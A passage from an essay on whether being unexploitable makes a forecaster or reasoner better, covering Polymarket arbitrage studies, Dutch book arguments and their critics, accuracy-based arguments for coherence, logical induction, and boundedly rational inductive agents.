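The results are still useful to anyone who wants consistent forecasts, for example to plan around several related events, because Yuan and colleagues removed most contradictions with no apparent loss of accuracy. But the argument from poker depends on a stronger claim, that becoming harder to exploit makes a forecaster better.

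### Coherence and accuracy in people

There is some evidence that making people's forecasts coherent improves them. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes work by Osherson and Vardi, who collected probabilities for related events from panels of human judges. Removing the contradictions within each judge's forecasts made those forecasts more accurate, and combining the whole panel's forecasts improved accuracy further.

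A theorem of de Finetti's gives reason to expect the first result when accuracy is measured by the Brier score. The theorem is about the total score over a set of related forecasts, so a correction can still make one of them worse, as in the election example.

Coherent judges could still be poor forecasters. On one dataset, the judges' average score after an exact correction was 0.272, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

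Psychologists have also studied coherence as a way to identify good forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) cites a paper by Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein on this use. Such a test could work even if coherence didn't improve accuracy, because people who reason carefully might be both coherent and accurate. Osherson and Vardi's result is more relevant to unexploitability as a standard, since they changed the forecasts and kept the forecasters the same.

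### How much money arbitrage makes on Polymarket

Prediction markets offer a test in which traders risk their own money. On Polymarket, people buy and sell YES shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and NO shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Suppose YES shares in the candidates in a three-way election cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. A trader can buy all three for 95 cents, and one of them will pay $1.

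Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such gaps in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so they could calculate average prices every few seconds and follow each account. The markets contained 17,218 yes-or-no questions, and 7,051 of these had at least one moment when the average prices of YES and NO totaled clearly less than $1. Of the 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes, 662 had a gap in prices between the outcomes.

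Two markets can also be logically related, for example if one is on who wins a state and the other is on the winning margin. The researchers used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections for such relations. It marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, but after an automatic check and a manual review, only 13 met the researchers' definition of dependence.

To estimate how much traders had made, Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's trades within about an hour of each other and compared the cost of the shares with their guaranteed payment. The estimated total was $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO shares in a single question and $29.0 million from different outcomes in the same market. Logically related markets contributed only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2.0 million.

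An hour is long enough for some of this money to have come from ordinary bets. Someone might buy YES at 40 cents, see the price rise on good news, and then buy NO at 45 cents. The pair guarantees a profit of 15 cents, but the trader took a risk on the first purchase, and the two prices may never have been available at the same time.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) therefore used stricter conditions. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and exchanged them through a special Polymarket facility within about ten seconds. They also left out arbitrage between YES and NO in a single question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 60 cents as an offer to sell NO at 40 cents. In a week of data, they found only 20 isolated moments when the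 YES and NO lists of offers did not match.

Gebele and colleagues' estimate for the same year was $291,424, about 1% of the $29.0 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to markets with several outcomes. Gebele and colleagues explain the difference by the two studies' different definitions of arbitrage. Both amounts are small compared with the more than $3.7 billion that people traded on Polymarket during the 2024 elections.

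### Why traders left gaps open

Part of the reason is that traders risk ending up with an ordinary bet. They cannot buy a complete set of shares in a single step, so one order may go through while another fails.

A trader may also have to wait months to be paid. Polymarket's exchange facility helps show how much this matters. In an election with candidates A, B and C, a NO share in A and a NO share in B are together worth $1 plus a YES share in C. Traders can exchange the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share immediately, but they cannot make the reverse exchange. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 price gaps that traders could cash in on at once and 2,098 in the other direction. Of the 624 gaps whose duration they examined, 366 had stayed open for at least 50 minutes.

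Waiting also affects prices that contain no arbitrage. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a NO share that would tie up the buyer's money for most of a year and earn about 4.2% if it paid out. NO therefore cost about 96 cents, and YES would cost about 4 cents if the two prices added up to $1. Traders who were certain the event would not happen might still leave the price there, because they could earn a similar return elsewhere. The 4 cents would then reflect the cost of waiting, not a belief that the event had a 4% chance.

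Differences between platforms create further gaps. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten platforms and found that prices for equivalent claims differed by 2–4% on average. A trader can buy YES on one platform and NO on another, but neither platform will cancel the two against each other, so the trader has to hold both until the event is over. Claims that look equivalent may also differ. In markets on the highest temperature in New York, one platform used a weather station in Central Park and another used LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who bought YES on one and NO on the other could have lost both bets.

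Logical induction ignores these costs because it counts a trader's winnings before the trader receives them. A person with limited savings might sensibly pass up a sure profit that takes months to arrive. A gap that nobody closes is therefore poor evidence that closing it would be worthless to a trader in the theory, or that anyone holds a false belief.

Arbitrage on Polymarket has become less profitable as more people have joined. The median profit from using the exchange facility fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026. This fits the idea that traders correct inconsistent prices, but neither study of Polymarket tests whether forecasts were more accurate in markets with fewer inconsistencies.

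### Traders that the tests leave out

Bob, who gave a probability of 100% to an event with a true probability of 60%, can avoid arbitrage by giving its opposite 0%. If he does this with many such events, a trader can still make money by betting against him every time. These bets are free, so the trader would lose nothing on the 60% of events that happen and win $1 on each of the others. No single bet is certain to win, so a test for arbitrage will not find this trader.

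Finding it requires outcomes and a record of many forecasts, as in tests of calibration. The ten rules compare at most four forecasts at a time, all made without knowledge of any outcome. The rules correspond to a few simple traders, so even a strong correlation between arbitrage scores and accuracy would be weak evidence about the value of resisting every efficient trader.

The tests also cover only a few months. A logical inductor may set any prices for a finite time, so it could break all ten rules on every question in these studies. The experiments can instead support a more practical standard, which limits how much certain traders can win by a certain date.

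Paleka and colleagues propose a harder test, in which an opponent searches for the checks that a particular forecaster is most likely to fail, as the adversaries in Go searched for KataGo's weaknesses. They also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so that researchers can measure a forecaster's consistency now and compare it with its accuracy over several years.

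## Whether losing bets shows bad reasoning

Poker players aim to win chips, so a strategy that loses chips to its best response fails by their own standard. A belief should instead be true, or at least well supported. *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937) linked belief to money by defining a probability as a price. If a bookmaker can win 20 cents by betting at someone's prices, showing that she also reasoned badly requires a further argument.

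### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, and philosophers have since filled in the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents the argument roughly as follows:

1. If someone's degree of belief in a claim is 60%, she should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents.
2. If her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can choose tickets at such prices that together guarantee her a loss.
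3. It is irrational to be open to a guaranteed loss.
4. Therefore, her degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability.

The second premise is a theorem, so the dispute is over the first, which connects beliefs to bets, and the third, which connects losses to irrationality.

### Refusing to bet

A heads-up poker player has to post a blind in every hand, so she can't protect herself by sitting out, whereas someone with incoherent prices can refuse to bet.

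One reply is to imagine a person who is forced to bet. She must announce her prices, and an opponent then decides how much to bet and on which side. The philosophers Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that incoherence is irrational in this situation, and that the conclusion extends to people who are not forced to bet.

However, forcing someone to bet can give her a reason to announce prices that differ from her beliefs. Suppose she thinks a mathematical claim is as likely to be true as false, and the bookmaker knows the answer. If she announces 50 cents, she is certain to lose 50 cents. If she announces $1, she loses nothing if the claim is true and $1 if it is false. Her expected loss is 50 cents either way, but only the second price gives her a chance of losing nothing. She might reasonably announce $1 while still being 50% confident, so the prices she announces when forced to bet don't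 reliably show whether her beliefs are reasonable.

A better reply is that everyday life already forces us to bet. The forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* treats every decision as a choice among bets from an imaginary bookmaker who pays in whatever the person values. Someone leaving home must either take an umbrella or go without one. Going without is a bet on dry weather, while taking it means accepting a small nuisance as insurance against rain.

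This reply shows that probabilities matter even to people who never gamble. But the weather, unlike a bookmaker's bets, isn't designed around her probabilities to guarantee that she loses. Her incoherent beliefs may lead her to make some poor decisions, but she might never face the particular combination of choices that forms a Dutch book.

### Nobody trying to win

A poker opponent has good reason to look for a player's weaknesses, but no one is trying to exploit most of our beliefs. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) notes that there are no clever bookmakers who know his degrees of belief and can make him bet. Even if there were, that would not show that his beliefs were at fault.

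Preparing for the worst is prudent for a company that publishes odds, since people will look for mistakes in them, but someone with private opinions about Roman history has little reason to do so.

The stronger answer is that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency in how the bettor values things. Brian Skyrms reads Ramsey this way, and Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops the idea. Suppose someone values two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She is willing to pay $1.20 for the pair. But the pair always pays exactly $1, so it is a dollar described in another way, and she presumably values a dollar at $1. Ramsey thought it absurd for someone's choices to depend on how the options are described. This fault, which she would have even if nobody ever offered her a bet, is what Armendt calls "divided-mind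 inconsistency", and he says that the bookmaker's profit merely makes it vivid.

This is a good defence of the Dutch book argument, but it weakens the analogy with poker. A player of matching pennies who shows heads 60% of the time does not contradict herself. She may know exactly how often she shows heads and how much she would lose to a clever opponent, and her only fault is that she can be exploited. If Skyrms and Armendt are right, the possible loss is the whole problem in poker, whereas in belief it is only a sign of inconsistency. Avoiding losses at poker is therefore little evidence about whether beliefs should be coherent.

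The defence also covers fewer cases than the original argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that anyone has proved it. A bookmaker who knows the proof can be sure of winning money from her. But she need not be giving two values to the same thing, since she may have only one opinion about the theorem. Logical induction mainly concerns uncertainty about mathematics, where a sure loss may reveal only that someone doesn't know something.

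### Sure gains

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent prices also make a guaranteed gain possible. Suppose someone again prices each of the two rain tickets at 60 cents, but this time the bookmaker buys them from her. She receives $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the possibility of a guaranteed loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a guaranteed gain seems an equally good reason to be incoherent. Hájek calls this the "Czech Book" argument.

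One obvious reply is that a bookmaker who wants to make money will not offer these bets. Hájek's reply is better because it doesn't depend on the bookmaker's motives. A sensible person accepts bets that favour her as well as fair ones. If she prices each ticket at 50 cents, she will sell both at 60 cents and make the same 20 cents, but she will refuse to buy both at 60 cents. A coherent person can therefore make the sure gain without being open to the sure loss.

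This works if the bookmaker makes the same offer to everyone. A generous bookmaker who always bought at the seller's own price would pay the incoherent person $1.20 and the coherent person only $1. Announcing incoherent prices would then earn more money, just as playing badly would earn a poker player more if someone rewarded her for it. Neither case shows that the beliefs behind the prices or the poker play are good.

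### Faulty beliefs without faulty preferences

Christensen agrees with Skyrms that the sure loss is only a symptom, but disagrees about what it is a symptom of. On the Ramsey–Skyrms reading, the inconsistency is in a person's preferences. Christensen asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought that rain was more likely than "rain or snow", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would not care about winning or losing any bet.

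His own version connects beliefs to bets through justification. A person who is two-thirds confident of a claim might not want to bet on it, since she may dislike risk. But other things being equal, her confidence justifies treating odds of 2 to 1 as fair. If someone can work out how to inflict a sure loss at a set of odds without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with those odds, and so something is also wrong with her beliefs if they justify treating all of those odds as fair.

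The argument's weak point is the assumption that someone who would accept each bet separately should also accept them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might, without making any mistake, accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would leave him without bus fare.

Christensen answered this in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. For them, two bets that are each fair are always fair together. He then argued that beliefs that are faulty in a simple agent are faulty in anyone. One objection, given in the encyclopedia entry, is that the fault may come from the combination of the agent's beliefs and her unusual preferences, not from the beliefs alone.

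Christensen offers intuitions about fair bets as support for coherence, not as conclusive proof. His argument makes coherence attractive for someone who knows how her claims are related. But it depends on some connection between beliefs and fair prices, and it doesn't show that ignorance of a difficult theorem is a fault.

### What logical induction adds

Logical induction avoids some of these objections by making betting part of the definition. The reasoner has to trade at her listed prices, much as a poker player has to post blinds. Garrabrant and colleagues use this requirement to define a property that some sequences of probabilities have, and they do not claim that real people have a duty to trade this way.

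The definition allows finite losses, so a logical inductor can lose money to a bookmaker who knows the proof of one theorem and still qualify. Under this standard, then, not every gap in someone's mathematical knowledge is a failure.

Logical induction is also lenient about changes of mind. Suppose a reasoner sells a share for 40 cents on Monday and buys it back for 60 cents on Tuesday. She has lost 20 cents, but she may have found new evidence in between. Christensen argues that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to agree in the way her beliefs at one time do. She may have good reason to distrust her future beliefs, for example if she expects to forget something. Logical induction allows any finite number of such losses, but not an endless series.

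None of this shows that a logical inductor reasons well. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on theorems to establish that. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make unlimited money.

The simplest example is the proof that prices converge. Suppose the price of a sentence kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high. It would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents. That would exploit the market, so a logical inductor's price for the sentence must converge.

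Another theorem concerns related claims that nobody has settled yet. Suppose a program takes a very long time to run, but a short proof shows that it can't output both 0 and 1. If the prices of "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" added up to clearly more than $1 for one such program after another, a trader could keep selling both and make unlimited money. A logical inductor therefore learns to keep the sum for each program close to or below $1, often long before anyone could finish running the programs.

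Similar reasoning leads to sensible probabilities for claims that look random. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for a series of distant digits, one in ten of which is a 7. A trader who sold one share at a time would gain 15 cents on nine bets out of ten and lose 85 cents on the other, for a profit of 50 cents per ten bets. The market can prevent this by lowering the price to 10 cents.

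Calibration follows from much the same argument. If claims priced near 70 cents came true 80% of the time, a trader could profit by buying all of them. But if the claims took too long to settle, the trader might accumulate large possible losses in the meantime. In general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, not that it stays there. They prove a stronger theorem for claims that the deductive process settles quickly enough.

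### Do the theorems carry the case?

The objections to the Dutch book argument are about whether people have to bet, whether anyone wants their money and what a loss reveals about them. The theorems don't depend on any of this, because they apply to every sequence of probabilities that meets the definition, even if no one ever places a bet. The traders are tests for patterns, and money is a way to keep score.

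Most of the properties also had supporters long before logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues trace approximate coherence to I. J. Good in 1950, the example of π's digits to Leonard Savage in 1967, and the principle that someone who knows something should know that they know it to Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. A single condition on computable beliefs implies all of these, which is better evidence for logical induction than its resemblance to a Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues cite both in its favour, but if the resemblance were the only support, logical induction would have most of the same problems as the Dutch book argument.

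If the case for unexploitability rests on the theorems, however, unexploitability is valuable only as a means to these properties. A reasoner who had the properties without being unexploitable would lack nothing important. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are close to an example. They fail the betting test because they no longer change, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them by the standard of what we originally wanted from beliefs.

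The theorems are mostly about what happens in the limit, so they also support the standard more as an account of ideal learning than as advice about what to believe today.

### Accuracy without an opponent

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence without using bets. He proposed a way to measure how far a set of beliefs is from the truth, and argued that every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Christensen had already cited a draft of this argument as a way to support coherence purely as an ideal for beliefs.

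The person who gives rain and no rain a probability of 60% each has errors of 0.4 and 0.6 if it rains, and their squares sum to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the sum is the same. If she had given each 50%, the sum would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She can tell that the second pair of probabilities is more accurate without knowing anything about the weather.

The reason is geometric. We can plot her two probabilities as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0), the truth if it rains, and (0, 1), the truth if it doesn't. Her point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there takes her at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem she ends up closer to both ends.

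The same geometry applies to Dutch books. The move lowers each of her probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5. If a trader sells her 0.1 shares of each ticket at 60 cents a share, the trader receives 12 cents and has to pay out 10 cents, for a sure profit of 2 cents. The move also reduces her total squared error by 0.02, whichever ticket wins. The trader's profit in this example therefore measures how much accuracy she could be sure of gaining by changing her probabilities.

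The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and we add up the errors without squaring them. Giving each candidate a probability of one third produces a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Giving all three a probability of zero is incoherent, but it produces a total error of 1, so by this measure it is more accurate whoever wins.

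A good reason to prefer squared errors is that unsquared errors reward exaggeration, which makes them a poor measure of accuracy. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely minimizes her expected squared error by forecasting 60%. With unsquared errors, she would do better to forecast 100%, which lowers her expected error from 0.48 to 0.40. But this defence already uses her probabilities to calculate the expected error, so a critic who doubts that beliefs should work like probabilities may not accept it.

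The accuracy argument has the same problem with mathematics as the Dutch book argument. It compares forecasts in every logically possible outcome, but a given digit of π has only one possible value, so any forecast short of certainty in that value is less accurate than it could be. To be useful to someone with limited time, the argument would have to compare her forecast only with forecasts she could have worked out, much as logical induction considers only traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

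For someone who can see how her claims are related, accuracy is a more direct reason to be coherent than the possibility of losing money. Incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they could be, even if nobody else exists. This makes poker less relevant, because poker strategies need protection from opponents who may exploit them.

### When choices affect payoffs

The goal of a decision, unlike that of a belief, can be the reward itself, as with chips in poker. Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard for agents that face one decision after another. In each round, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. They call an agent that meets the standard a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

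The agent has a list of hypotheses. Each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard has two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in these tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

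Suppose that in each round the agent can take 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the 60 cents and promises 60 cents. The payoff always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent may estimate less than 60 cents only finitely many times. By the first condition, the agent has to earn at least 60 cents on average. If it can't predict the digits, the tickets pay an average of 50 cents, so it has to take the 60 cents in nearly every round.

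Oesterheld and Demski build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, but none can bid more than the reward it has promised or the money it has. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round n.

Suppose the cautious hypothesis is first on the list and a boastful one, which recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents, is second. Over a million rounds, the boastful hypothesis receives an allowance of about $3.60. To outbid the cautious one, it has to pay more than 60 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents on average. It therefore loses more than 10 cents per test on average, and its allowance covers only about 36 tests. The allowance keeps growing, so the tests never stop, but they become very rare.

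The auction also limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards over a finite number of rounds. Hypotheses can't go into debt, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the total allowance. With the allowance in the example, that is less than $24 over a million rounds, however many hypotheses there are. This limit doesn't determine how soon the agent will discover a good hypothesis.

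An agent of this kind needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and Demski prove that the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, but some extra time is unavoidable. The logical induction algorithm needs far more computation because it searches for prices by brute force.

The standard protects against money pumps, schemes that leave someone worse off through a series of her own choices. If an efficient method can find an option in every round that guarantees at least a certain amount, a BRIA will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This guarantee doesn't require the agent to set prices or trade with anyone who asks.

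The approach differs most from poker when a reward depends on what the agent will do. In one example, the first option pays 50 cents. The second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact, including its own choice, would always see that the other option was better, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

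Regret, which CFR uses to solve poker, is misleading here. Each time the agent took 50 cents, its regret for not choosing the option that would supposedly have paid $1 would grow by 50 cents. Such calculations make sense in poker because the rules determine what every action would have earned against a given strategy. Oesterheld and Demski avoid these calculations by defining only the rewards that the agent receives.

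This also explains why it isn't enough for an agent to predict each option's reward with a logical inductor and choose the option with the highest prediction. If the agent never takes an option, it never learns what reward it would have received, so a mistaken prediction can last forever. A BRIA has to test hypotheses that promise higher rewards. The theory can require these tests because every reward lies between 0 and 1 and another decision always follows, but they would be dangerous for an agent that might not survive one.

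In games, however, a BRIA can do much worse than an equilibrium player. It is guaranteed only what a player could secure without randomizing. In matching pennies that is nothing, because an opponent who predicts the player's choice wins every round. One of Oesterheld and Demski's theorems therefore implies that two BRIAs can settle into a pattern in which one wins about 99% of the rounds, whereas a player who secretly tossed a fair coin would win half the time. The winning BRIA can also win the rounds in which the loser tests a hypothesis that predicts higher winnings.

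The same theorem allows for cooperation. Suppose two players earn 60 cents each if both cooperate and 30 cents each if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperative partner earns $1, and the partner gets nothing. Players who minimize regret learn to betray each other, because betrayal would have paid more in every round. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate if each also betrays in the rounds when the other tests betrayal. Those tests then earn only 30 cents, so a hypothesis that predicted 90 cents from betrayal loses credibility.

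Under BRIA theory, losing money is the same as failing at one's goal, but only because the theory is a standard for choices instead of beliefs. Oesterheld and Demski leave open whether a stronger version of their standard could also imply the kinds of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors.
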